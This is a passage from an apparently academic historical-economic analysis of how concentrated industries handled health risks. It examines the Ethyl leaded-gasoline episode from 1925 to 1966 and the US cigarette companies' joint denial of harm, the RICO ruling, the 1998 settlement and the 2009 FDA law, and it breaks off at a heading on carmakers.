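Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline on 5 May 1925, after about 300 million gallons had been sold. On 20 May, around a hundred people from industry, labour, universities and government met in Washington at the invitation of Surgeon General Cumming. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the opening speeches. Cumming told the meeting that no federal law let him control the shipment of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. His service had also had no money for a study, so the Bureau of Mines had done the first one. Henderson pointed out that the law would have covered gasoline fully if it had been a food.

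Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Many geologists then thought American oil would run out within a few decades, and the additive allowed more efficient engines that would make it last longer. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading American authority on lead poisoning, replied that it might be possible to control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country. Henderson had already warned that the poisoning would come on so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. He wanted companies to prove such a substance harmless before they sold it.

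Most of the health officials present disagreed with the two of them. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the big cities' statistics would justify a health commissioner in stopping sales. As a compromise, the conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who would report by January, and required that only public money fund their work.

This was the only period when independent evidence was expected. Government investigators in Dayton and Cincinnati examined 252 men. Of these, 77 were drivers who had used leaded gasoline for up to two years, and 57 worked in garages or filling stations that handled it. The comparison groups were 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who used unleaded fuel, and 61 men from two factories with heavy lead dust. Men exposed to leaded gasoline had stored more lead in their bodies, and some had stippled red blood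 cells, a sign that lead had affected their blood. Nobody showed clear signs of lead poisoning.

The experts also needed to know how much lead people would breathe in the street. One of them, Reid Hunt of Harvard, made what he called a very tentative estimate of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre of air. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. A later five-year study of Cincinnati found an average of about 2 micrograms, a hundred times as much, though some of that lead came from sources other than gasoline.

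In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) concluded on 17 January that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that states regulated its distribution and use. They had studied few men for a short time, and they warned that wide use might create very different conditions. They also warned that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the investigation, which they wrote "must not be allowed to lapse".

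Newspapers reported that leaded gasoline was safe, and in May 1926 signs went up at filling stations saying that Ethyl was back. Experts had proposed detailed rules for factories, mixing plants and garages. Ethyl's president promised to follow them voluntarily, and no state ever made them law. Officials later thought his promise had removed the pressure for state regulation, so it seems to have worked much as voluntary restraint does in the model of Maxwell and colleagues.

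### Kehoe's laboratory

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, took over the research. General Motors had hired him in 1924 to look into the dangers at its lead plants, and he became Ethyl's chief medical consultant the next year. General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl founded his laboratory with a $130,000 gift, and the lead industry paid his salary for half a century, according to a 2000 investigation in The Nation. After his own study found no evidence of a hazard, Kehoe wrote in 1928 that the public need not pay to repeat such expensive studies, and that the industry should continue them under the government's supervision.

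Funding a laboratory on this scale fit Olson's logic. The founding gift was less than 1 percent of the yearly receipts Midgley had forecast, and Ethyl, as the only seller of the additive, had a far larger stake in reassuring research than any single refiner.

Kehoe held that people had always absorbed some lead from food and water, that the body excreted it, that it did no harm below a certain level, and that the public was far below that level. To support these claims, he measured lead in food, blood and urine, and fed a few people known doses for up to four years. Lead kept building up in their bodies throughout the experiment, but none of them became ill. Based on such work, he set the danger threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and doctors used it until 1980.

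Kehoe's research had a weak baseline, because the people he treated as normal in the first results he presented, at the 1925 conference, also had lead in their bodies. David Edsall of Harvard took this as a sign that something had gone wrong with the method, but Kehoe came to treat it as natural. If everyone in a comparison group has already absorbed lead from industry, the extra lead in a garage worker looks small, so the level Kehoe considered safe rose with the contamination he was supposed to be measuring.

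Later writers used the name "Kehoe rule" for the policy that accompanied this research, under which a product stays on sale until its critics prove it harmful. Alan Loeb, a historian and former government lawyer, pointed out that Ethyl could not lose under it. If the additive was safe, the company had behaved responsibly, and if it was dangerous, sales would continue for the many years that proof would take. Henderson had wanted the maker to have to prove safety instead. Critics will find it hard to prove harm when the maker runs the only laboratory that could supply the proof, and Kehoe told senators in 1966 that his laboratory was then the only source of new information on the subject.

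Ethyl also used the government to quiet its competitors. One refiner had been advertising that its gasoline needed no dangerous chemicals. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, acting on Ethyl's complaint, ordered rivals to stop disparaging leaded gasoline and declared the fuel "entirely safe to the health of motorists and the public". By then, nine in ten gallons of gasoline sold in America contained lead.

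Ethyl's position as sole seller did make people safer from one hazard. Men who cleaned out old storage tanks for leaded gasoline kept getting poisoned, and by 1940 about fifteen had died. Ethyl then sent its own technical and sales staff to supervise every such cleaning job in the country. Kehoe later reported that the poisonings almost stopped. He worked for Ethyl, but the Public Health Service also knew of no cases of lead poisoning in the manufacture or blending of the additive after 1926. Hundreds of competing sellers could hardly have organised such supervision. But the precautions were cheap and the deaths were impossible to deny, while a finding that exhaust fumes were harmful would have threatened the whole business.

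### The request to add more lead

In late 1958 Ethyl's president asked the Surgeon General for advice on raising the limit on lead additive from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon. The experts of 1926 had taken the old limit from the commercial practice of the day, and it had no medical basis. The government still had no legal power over the matter, so the Surgeon General appointed another group of specialists, who met for two days in January 1959. Ethyl, DuPont and Kehoe presented most of the technical and medical evidence. One of the specialists, William Yant, had represented the Bureau of Mines at the 1925 conference.

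Their conclusions are in the US Public Health Service's *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959). American consumption of the additive had grown from about 1 million pounds in 1926 to 510 million in 1956, and Howell and colleagues had warned that such widespread use might change the situation. The specialists called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies that the 1926 experts recommended, because this left no baseline for comparison. They noted that some authorities thought Americans were already close to the tolerable limit of lead absorption, but they approved the increase.

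They did attach two conditions: the average amount of lead additive per gallon could rise by no more than 0.25 cubic centimetres a year, and it had to stay below 3.2 after five years. But these limits required no change to Ethyl's plans, since the company already forecast an average of 3.07 by 1963, with yearly increases slightly under 0.25.

### Clair Patterson and the 1966 hearings

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe from outside medicine. Patterson had worked out the age of the earth from the lead that decaying uranium leaves in meteorites. He had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it everywhere, including in the air, the water and his own hair. That led him to suspect that earlier researchers had mistaken the modern level of lead for the natural one.

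In 1965 Patterson published an article arguing that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times its natural amount of lead, and that people's bodies held about a hundred times the natural amount. He concluded that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He also attacked Kehoe's threshold as an opinion without evidence. Kehoe, who reviewed the article for the journal, thought Patterson woefully ignorant but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Patterson's later work on polar ice and sea sediments supported his conclusions.

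Kehoe and Patterson both testified before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee in the summer of 1966. Kehoe said that he and his colleagues had looked for harm to the general public from leaded gasoline for thirty years and found none. Patterson criticised the health agencies for working with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. By his account, Ethyl's representatives had visited him after his article appeared and tried to buy him out with research money. He then lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute, and members of his university's governing board pressed for his dismissal. It is unclear how far Ethyl was responsible for any of this. Patterson's article did not show that anyone had fallen ill, but it removed the comparison on which Kehoe had based his reassurance. One scientist with a clean laboratory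 and another source of money was enough to do this.

### Whether the companies knew of alternatives

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. Kovarik's research in the General Motors papers leaves little doubt that Midgley knew this was untrue. In 1920 he had applied for a patent on an anti-knock blend of alcohol and gasoline. In October 1921 he had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on fuel that was 30 percent alcohol. General Motors' contracts with its distributors treated a dose of lead as equal to adding 40 percent benzene, a liquid made from coal. Kettering had also been excited about iron carbonyl, a German additive that he described in a telegram as cheap and "non-poisonous".

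It is harder to tell whether any of these could have replaced lead nationwide. Kettering calculated around 1921 that running every car on alcohol would take over half the nation's farmland. Kovarik objects that a blend with 20 or 30 percent alcohol would have been enough to stop the knock. That is fair, but on Kettering's figure a 20 percent blend in every tank would still have used about a tenth of the farmland. Prohibition also made it awkward even to experiment with alcohol. Iron carbonyl seemed to foul spark plugs and wear out engines, though its German makers denied it.

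Better refining looks like the strongest alternative to lead. Kovarik reports that new refinery methods raised the anti-knock quality of gasoline by 20 to 30 points on the later octane scale, compared with about 9 for the usual dose of lead. The judge in the 1939 antitrust case found that refiners could reach a high octane rating in other ways, but that most used lead for part of the increase because it was economical. So Midgley's claim was false, but a ban on lead would probably have made good gasoline more expensive for some years.

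General Motors also had reason to prefer lead because it could patent the additive and earn money on every treated gallon, whereas anybody could distil alcohol. The existing substitutes would have earned money mainly for farmers, coal companies and rival refiners.

### Whether concentration was to blame

The weakness of the Public Health Service only partly explains why leaded gasoline stayed on the market. The service had little money and no legal authority in 1925, and it still had no authority in 1959. It had also turned down the chance to do its own experiments in 1922, before the companies had put any pressure on it. The federal government would probably have done just as little if fifty small producers had made the additive. But cities and states had the power to ban leaded gasoline, and they used it. New York City kept its ban for more than three years. The service's weakness also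 doesn't explain why Cumming himself urged the city to lift the ban in 1928, or why he later wrote letters introducing Ethyl's president to health officials abroad.

The evidence in 1926 was uncertain, and the decision to let sales resume looks defensible given what the experts had seen. Frederick Flinn, a Columbia researcher whom Ethyl was paying, wrote privately that he was confused about whether the public was at risk, though he was convinced there was some hazard. Uncertainty explains much less about the next forty years, because the experts had described the study that would reduce it and believed the methods of the day were good enough to carry it out.

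Concentration therefore seems a poor explanation for the return of leaded gasoline in 1926, but a better one for why nobody reopened the question afterwards. A weak government did not do the research, and a single seller with a very profitable patent could afford to do it instead. Refiners might have had reason to publicise the danger, but their licences gave them a share in the product. The arrival of new sellers after 1946 changed little. In 1959 DuPont joined Ethyl in arguing for more lead, so the companies' common interest in the product probably mattered more than their number.

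Four of the six conditions were missing: the companies had no equally profitable substitute, shared ownership tied their interests together, independent evidence stopped after 1926, and no harsher law or serious lawsuit threatened them. The other two were present but had little effect: lead was a small part of the business of General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont, and anyone with a laboratory could measure how much of it was in a gallon. General Motors and Standard sold Ethyl in 1962, before regulators began to remove lead from gasoline in the 1970s. Ethyl was a monopoly, so it could fund its own research without consulting anyone, whereas the cigarette companies had to agree with one another before setting up a joint research body.

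## Company archives and court findings: cigarettes since 1953

The American cigarette companies had no common patent and no joint subsidiary to hold them together. Six of them sold nearly all the country's cigarettes in the early 1950s, and each spent heavily to take customers from the other five. American Tobacco kept a tally of brand shares, and Retrowow's *Cigarette brands from the 1950s* reproduces its figures for 1952, the year before the companies began to work together. Adding up each company's brands gives these shares:

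| Company | Brands on the list | Share of sales, 1952 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| American Tobacco | Lucky Strike, Pall Mall, Herbert Tareyton | 32.6 |
| R.J. Reynolds | Camel | 26.5 |
| Liggett & Myers | Chesterfield, in two sizes | 17.2 |
| Philip Morris | Philip Morris | 9.2 |
| Lorillard | Old Gold | 6.0 |
| Brown & Williamson | Raleigh, Viceroy | 2.8 |

The list leaves out smaller brands such as Brown & Williamson's Kool, so some companies' true shares were a little higher. Even without those brands, the top four companies had over 85 percent of the market, and the HHI was about 2,200.

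Smokers switched brands quickly. TIME reported that in 1950 sales of Pall Mall rose 38 percent and sales of Philip Morris nearly 20 percent, while sales of Lucky Strike fell almost 10 percent. Companies also competed on health claims. In 1943 Philip Morris advertised that doctors had found its cigarettes less irritating. In 1946 Brown & Williamson hired the baseball player Babe Ruth to tell smokers that no leading brand was safer than Raleigh.

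### The Plaza Hotel meeting

In 1950 scientists in the United States and Britain reported that people with lung cancer were much more likely than others to be heavy smokers. In late 1953 American researchers announced that they had produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on the animals' skin. Smokers were alarmed, and cigarette sales fell.

In mid-December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought the industry's leaders together at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The presidents of five companies met there with Hill and Knowlton, a public relations firm. Liggett & Myers stayed away because its managers thought it best to ignore the controversy. The executives feared for the industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*.

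Saloojee and Dagli report in *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health* that participants at the meeting proposed setting aside competition on legal, political and social questions that affected the whole industry. The companies also promised not to compete on safety. The federal appeals ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (D.C. Circuit, 2009) quotes a planning memo by the public relations firm. Under the agreement, no company would claim that a filter, a longer cigarette or better tobacco made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". The temptation to compete on safety was real, because one company's research director had remarked that year how wonderful it would be to sell the first cancer-free cigarette, and what that could do to the competition.

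On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. It reached an estimated 43 million people, more than a quarter of the US population. The companies said that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They pledged to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a respected scientist and an advisory board with no stake in the industry.

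The research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill and Knowlton ran it from the floor below the firm's own offices in the Empire State Building, according to *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a Tobacco Tactics page by University of Bath researchers who study the industry. Over about forty years, the companies disclosed more than $300 million in research spending through it.

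Unlike Kehoe's laboratory, which had studied lead, the committee spent little of its money on the question in the advertisement. In 1959 its scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Little testified in a 1960 court case that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer. The committee also did no epidemiology, which compares disease rates in groups of people and had produced the strongest evidence against cigarettes. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it had funded thought their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

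By about 1960 many people regarded the committee as "only a smokescreen", according to TIME's *The Controversial Princess*. Liggett & Myers agreed, observing in 1958 that repeating "not proven" against mounting evidence had discredited the committee. The companies still funded it for another four decades, probably for reasons other than persuading scientists. Notes from a 1978 meeting of company officials confirm that they valued it mainly for public relations.

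### Why each company needed the others to keep quiet

A company that admitted smoking causes cancer would have lost some of its customers and given sick smokers evidence to use in court. American law allowed people to sue a manufacturer that had sold them a dangerous product without warning, but much of the difficulty for smokers was proving that cigarettes had caused their illness. Because the companies sold much the same product, one company's admission would also have helped smokers sue the other five.

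A small company still had some reason to admit the danger. Suppose one with 6 percent of the market announces that cigarettes cause cancer but that its new filter removes most of the danger. A tenth of all smokers quit, and a tenth of the remaining smokers of other brands switch to the new filter. The company's sales more than double, from 6 to almost 14 percent of the original market. A company that starts with 33 percent ends up with less than 36. So on sales alone, the smallest companies had the most to gain from such an announcement. The threat of lawsuits discouraged them, since a small company would have to answer for every cigarette it had ever sold and had less money to pay the damages.

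The companies kept their agreement not to admit harm better than their agreement not to compete on safety. Filtered cigarettes grew from under 1 percent of the market in 1950 to about half in 1960. The companies advertised them with tar and nicotine figures, leaving smokers to infer that the filters were meant to reduce harm. Older brands lost market share, and Camel's fell from 26 percent in 1952 to 14 percent in 1959.

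This competition did not make smokers much safer. According to the evidence the D.C. Circuit reviewed, the companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that people who switched to low-tar cigarettes inhaled more deeply, took more puffs or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers. Smokers who did this took in as much tar as before. The companies understood this effect better than the government's experts did, but they kept selling the brands as a safer choice.

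### Lawyers, joint funding and Operation Berkshire

The companies' lawyers did much to keep them united. In 1966 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote to British American Tobacco in London to urge the companies to resist Congress and the Federal Trade Commission together, in part by attacking the studies that linked smoking to disease. The joint research council also paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable findings and witnesses for lawsuits. Moving research through lawyers could also help keep it secret, because American courts normally protect communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure.

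In the late 1980s the companies used the same method on secondhand smoke. Saloojee and Dagli report that the Washington law firm Covington & Burling coordinated a network of paid scientists in several countries, and that, according to a British American Tobacco memo, lawyers would filter the research proposals to remove sensitive areas. Sharing the cost of the lawyers and the science also made it harder for any company to break from the common position, since it would have to disown research it had paid for.

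The agreement became international in 1977. In late 1976 Tony Garrett, the head of Imperial Tobacco in Britain, proposed that the leading companies meet to prepare a joint defence on smoking and health. A Philip Morris memo records the proposal (SourceWatch, *December, 1976 "Memorandum to File" by Hugh Cullman*). The companies called the plan Operation Berkshire. In *Operation Berkshire*, Francey and Chapman (2000) call it a conspiracy and see it as proof of the collusion that health campaigners had long suspected.

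Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, British American Tobacco, Imperial, Gallaher, Rothmans and the German company Reemtsma set up a permanent body, the International Committee on Smoking Issues. McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone (2008), in *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, reconstructed its work from about a thousand internal documents. The members agreed to "hold the line" on what they would admit to their own governments. They would fight any warning label that implied smoking caused disease and would not make health claims in their advertising. By 1984, under a new name, the body had 69 members in 57 countries.

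The body kept a low profile, partly to avoid attention from antitrust authorities. It also turned down requests for a voluntary advertising code because a marketing agreement among rivals might break competition law, though the companies worried much less about agreeing on what to say about cancer.

The members disagreed more than one would expect in a conspiracy. A working party on medical research told the board that several of its position papers were biased and inaccurate, and called the plan to pursue only favourable research "unethical" and "downright stupid". The board disbanded the working party in 1979. Gallaher left in 1980, saying that membership took too much time. Imperial feared that the position papers would weaken its defence in future lawsuits.

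The cigarette companies commissioned a British firm to study whether advertising made people smoke more, for use against a possible European restriction on advertising. The consultants found no significant effect of advertising, as the companies wanted, but they also found that higher prices reduced smoking. When the consultants would not drop the second finding, the companies decided not to give the European Commission the results, because some governments might have responded by raising prices. The European Community did not enact the advertising law, though McDaniel and colleagues cannot say how much the companies' campaign contributed to this outcome.

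### What Judge Kessler found

In 1999 the Justice Department sued nine cigarette companies and two of their trade associations under RICO, a law that Congress had written mainly against organised crime. The government had to prove that the defendants had run a joint enterprise through a pattern of fraud. It listed 148 acts of mail or wire fraud, beginning with the "Frank Statement". Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury in a nine-month trial that began in September 2004. The evidence included live testimony from 84 witnesses, written testimony from 162 and almost 14,000 exhibits.

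Kessler ruled for the government in August 2006. She found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease and that nicotine is addictive. She also found that they had lied about controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted, about the benefits of light cigarettes and about marketing to young people. She found that they had hidden or destroyed documents and research to keep the truth from the public and limit their liability in court. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling in 2009 but dismissed the trade associations from the case.

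Kessler did not accept every charge. She concluded that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. This fits the theory that a few dominant companies should find it easier to lobby together than to hold back a safer product together. But Liggett's experience fits the government's version. In the 1970s it developed a cigarette treated with palladium that caused far fewer tumours in mice, and never sold it. James Mold, who led the project, later testified that the company's lawyers had obstructed it because selling a safer cigarette would imply that the others were dangerous.

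The judgment cost the companies little. During the trial, the appeals court ruled that the government could not legally take their past profits. The government then asked for $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, and later cut its demands to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler awarded neither amount, saying she was bound by the appeals ruling. Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the outcome "a largely moral victory".

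She did order the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar", to publish corrective statements, and to keep their internal documents public. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* gives the term for the documents as 15 years. The companies fought over the wording of the corrections for more than a decade. The Justice Department announced a later order requiring shops to display signs stating that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans a day. The signs stayed up until mid-2025.

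### Rules the companies accepted, 1965 to 1971

Long before 1996 the same companies had accepted rules that suited them. In 1965 Congress required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The companies accepted the warning because the law also barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health warning on the pack. When a national law overrides state laws, lawyers call it preemption. The companies later used the warning in court to argue that smokers had known the risks.

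A planning document prepared for a large British company in 1989 acknowledged that voluntary agreements on labels and marketing were ineffective, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Cigarette companies promoted these agreements to forestall binding rules and gain access to officials.

In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, effective January 1971. The companies had opposed the idea only briefly. In 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told senators that the industry would voluntarily stop broadcast advertising if Congress exempted it from antitrust law so that the companies could agree to stop together. Broadcasters, who stood to lose the revenue, were less willing.

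Cigarette companies used much of their advertising to keep competitors from taking their customers. Suppose two companies each spend $50 million a year on television advertising. If both stop, each saves $50 million and keeps roughly the same customers, but if only one stops, it loses customers to the other. They need an agreement to stop together, which antitrust law forbids, but a statute that binds them both has the same effect. Total spending on cigarette advertising fell from about $360 million in 1970 to about $250 million in 1971.

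The advertising ban also ended most anti-smoking messages on the air. Since 1967 the government had required broadcasters that ran cigarette commercials to give free time to messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell from about 4,280 a year in 1967 to about 3,985 in 1970. Once the commercials stopped, the requirement no longer applied, and by 1973 consumption was back up to about 4,150. Other changes in those years may explain the rise, but the ban did not bring the fall in smoking that its supporters hoped for. It also removed the quickest way to introduce new brands to smokers. The ban probably helped the companies more, and the public less, than any other rule they accepted.

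### Liggett breaks ranks

For forty years after the first lawsuit by a smoker, in 1954, no cigarette company paid damages or settled a health claim. The companies appealed every loss and outspent individual smokers. In 1994 Mississippi sued them for what it had spent treating sick smokers on public health insurance. The state had far more money than a lung cancer patient, and the companies could not argue to a jury that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Other states followed. Also in 1994, internal documents from Brown & Williamson leaked to researchers and the press.

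Liggett, which by then had about 2 percent of the market, settled first. Its controlling owner was the financier Bennett LeBow, who was also trying to force changes at the parent company of R.J. Reynolds. In March 1996 Liggett settled with five states and with the lawyers in a large class action, agreeing to pay a small part of its future profits. In March 1997 it reached a much broader agreement with 22 states. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and acknowledged that the industry had marketed to minors. It promised a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years and agreed to hand over documents, including records of joint meetings with the other companies' lawyers. The other companies went to court to stop the release of the documents.

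Settling made more sense for Liggett than it would have for Philip Morris. A company has to pay lawyers to defend a case whether it has 2 percent of the market or 50, so the cost weighed far more heavily on Liggett, and a defeat in court could have bankrupted it. LeBow may also have hoped that a settlement would make a takeover of Reynolds more attractive to Reynolds's shareholders. Liggett had these reasons to settle whether or not its view of smoking had changed, and it went on selling cigarettes.

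Liggett was the only company that skipped the Plaza Hotel meeting. It joined the collective effort later and was the first to leave. Kessler found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy, citing its admissions, its new disclosures on packs, its voluntary limits on advertising and its help to the states. She imposed no order against it.

Within weeks of Liggett's second agreement, the four largest companies opened negotiations with the states. Liggett's documents probably hastened the talks, because the other companies could see that the states would soon know what they had said to one another. But the companies were already under pressure from a growing number of state lawsuits and from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996. The number of companies had little to do with the change. Philip Morris, Reynolds and Brown & Williamson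 made about 90 percent of American cigarettes in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Tobacco Industry in Domestic and World Markets*, so the industry was at least as concentrated as it had been in 1953.

### The settlement of 1998

In June 1997 the large companies helped to write a proposed national law on smoking, agreeing to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation in return for limits on future lawsuits. Senator John McCain's bill raised the payment to more than $500 billion and offered them less protection. The companies withdrew their support and campaigned against the bill, spending over $43 million on lobbying in the first half of 1998, according to Saloojee and Dagli. They argued about taxes and big government instead of health, and the bill died in the Senate within a year of the 1997 agreement.

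The companies then settled with the states directly. Four states had already made separate agreements worth about $40 billion over 25 years. On 23 November 1998 Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46, the District of Columbia and five territories. The companies promised to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded clothing and most sponsorship. They also had to close the Council for Tobacco Research and their lobbying and publicity arm, the Tobacco Institute, and to put millions of internal documents on public websites. The states dropped their claims for past medical costs.

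The payments worked like a tax on each pack. Each company's yearly bill depended on how many cigarettes it sold that year, not on its past sales, so a company that had done great harm for decades but now sold little would pay little. Americans then smoked about 23 billion packs a year, so the two sets of settlements, spread evenly over 25 years, came to a little over 40 cents a pack. Philip Morris and Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack the day the agreement was signed, passing nearly the whole cost on to smokers.

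A price rise like that normally attracts cheaper competitors, and the agreement contained several terms to keep them small.

- Small companies that joined promptly paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share, or up to 125 percent of their 1997 share if that was higher. They owed payments on anything beyond that, so the agreement rewarded them for staying roughly the size they were. Liggett joined on these terms.
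- Companies that stayed out had to deposit a similar amount per cigarette in an escrow account for 25 years, under laws that the states agreed to pass. The money would be there if a state later won a lawsuit against them.
- If the signers lost too much of the market to outsiders because of the agreement, they could reduce their payments to any state that had not enforced its escrow law. Each state therefore had a financial interest in protecting the signers' market share.

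There was a fair argument for such terms, because a company that had never signed could otherwise undercut the others by paying nothing for the harm its cigarettes did. But a new company had not taken part in the forty years of deception, and the states had not shown that it owed them anything. Companies that had not signed still gained several percent of the market by 2003, and the states then tightened their escrow laws. Oye and Maxwell's term "cartelization by regulation" describes the arrangement well.

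### Philip Morris and the FDA law of 2009

The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given the FDA authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which had fought the agency in that case, then supported a law to grant that authority. It negotiated the outline with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading health group, and lobbied for the bill over several sessions of Congress. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill. Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes, and opponents called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after its main brand.

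President Obama signed the law in June 2009. It gave the FDA power over what companies put in cigarettes and how they sell them, with the companies paying the agency's costs. It banned fruit and candy flavours but not menthol. The FDA may lower nicotine levels but may not reduce them to zero or ban cigarettes altogether. To sell a product introduced after February 2007, a company needs the agency's permission or has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to an older one. Marlboro was already on sale, so it needed no permission. Tighter limits on advertising also help Marlboro because it is already well known.

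Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued to overturn the marketing rules in 2009, but Philip Morris did not join them. Some of the companies also asked Kessler to lift her 2006 order, arguing that FDA oversight under the new law had made it unnecessary. She refused in 2011 because she did not think the law had removed the likelihood of further fraud.

The 1998 settlement probably benefited the public more than the incumbents. Americans smoked about 6 percent fewer cigarettes the year after the 45-cent price rise. The proportion of high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to under 4 percent in the early 2020s, though taxes, smoking bans and electronic cigarettes also contributed. The companies gained predictability and protection from newcomers, which mattered a great deal to their shareholders but less than the health of several million people. A harder objection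 to answer is that legislatures could have raised cigarette taxes by the same amount without protecting any company's market share, but they had not done so, partly because the industry was so good at lobbying them.

The 2009 law looks better for the incumbents. In the law's first fifteen years, the FDA made little use of its new powers over cigarettes themselves. It removed flavoured cigarettes that few people bought, and courts blocked its first set of picture warnings. Congress, not the agency, raised the national minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019.

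In January 2025 the FDA proposed limiting nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, low enough that cigarettes would probably no longer sustain addiction. The same month, the new Trump administration withdrew a plan to ban menthol cigarettes, and a federal judge in Texas postponed a second set of picture warnings. In April the government put the head of the FDA's tobacco centre on leave and cut its staff. As of 2026, menthol cigarettes are still legal under federal law, and no nicotine limit is in force. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, opposed the menthol ban, although Philip Morris had done more than any other company to give the FDA the power to impose one.

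### Which conditions changed after 1996

Three of the six conditions changed in the years around Liggett's defection. The companies faced a serious threat of worse liability for the first time when states began to sue. Their interests diverged, first when Liggett decided that it could not afford to keep fighting and later when Philip Morris saw more benefit in FDA regulation than Reynolds did. The companies could also profit from a rule, or at least protect their profits, because the 1998 agreement and the 2009 law both favoured established sellers.

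Independent scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, and the Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964, yet the companies kept disputing it for another three decades. In the 1990s, evidence emerged of what the companies themselves had known, which turned a medical dispute into a fraud case. Having other lines of business made little difference. Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985 and Kraft in 1988, and Reynolds merged with Nabisco in 1985, but both companies went on denying that smoking caused disease for another decade or more. Cigarettes still brought in a large part of their profits, so this is at best a partial test of whether other lines of business matter. Compliance with advertising limits was easy to check throughout, since anyone could see a television commercial or a billboard.

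The three changes came close together, so it is difficult to say which mattered most, though comparing the companies helps a little. All of them faced the state lawsuits, but Liggett settled a year before the others began to negotiate, so the threat of liability alone does not explain the order in which they gave way. Liggett's weakness alone does not explain its timing either, because the company had been small and weak for years and had kept quiet until the states sued.

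### What the archives can and cannot establish

Lawsuits have released more than 47 million pages of tobacco company documents, a far fuller record than historians have for leaded gasoline. The documents are very good evidence of intent. In 1958 three British scientists visited the American industry's leading officials and scientists and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The companies kept denying this publicly for forty years. Some executives may have been honestly mistaken in 1953, when, according to industry lawyer Edwin Jacob, many officials expected the cancer claims to prove false. The private papers make it very hard to believe that executives were still honestly mistaken in the 1960s and later, a possibility the press releases alone could not rule out.

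The files are equally good evidence of coordination. Minutes, shared budgets and a written pledge to keep to a common position prove that the companies agreed, whereas six rivals could have said the same thing because they had the same interests. Economists who study prices seldom get such direct evidence of coordination.

The record is still incomplete, partly because of the companies themselves. In 2004 Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents, and she fined the company $2.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. McDaniel and colleagues think their account is conservative for this reason. Researchers also have to guess which papers mattered, because a memo shows what its writer thought, but the company may have ignored it. Plaintiffs' lawyers asked for documents that would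 help their case, so papers that are dull or reflect well on the companies are probably underrepresented.

It is much harder to learn from company files what difference the companies made. *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), a report by a World Health Organization expert committee, describes a long campaign to discredit the WHO and cut its tobacco budgets. The committee thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had caused significant harm, but conceded that the number of lives lost may never be known. Estimating it would require knowing how many people would have quit, and how many governments would have acted, if the companies had told the truth.

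Historians also can't tell from the archives how often concentrated industries behave this way, since they have these papers only because of lawsuits. A fair estimate would require the private files of other industries with five or six large producers, including those that nobody had reason to sue.

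## Competition cases: carmakers who agreed to hold back pollution controls

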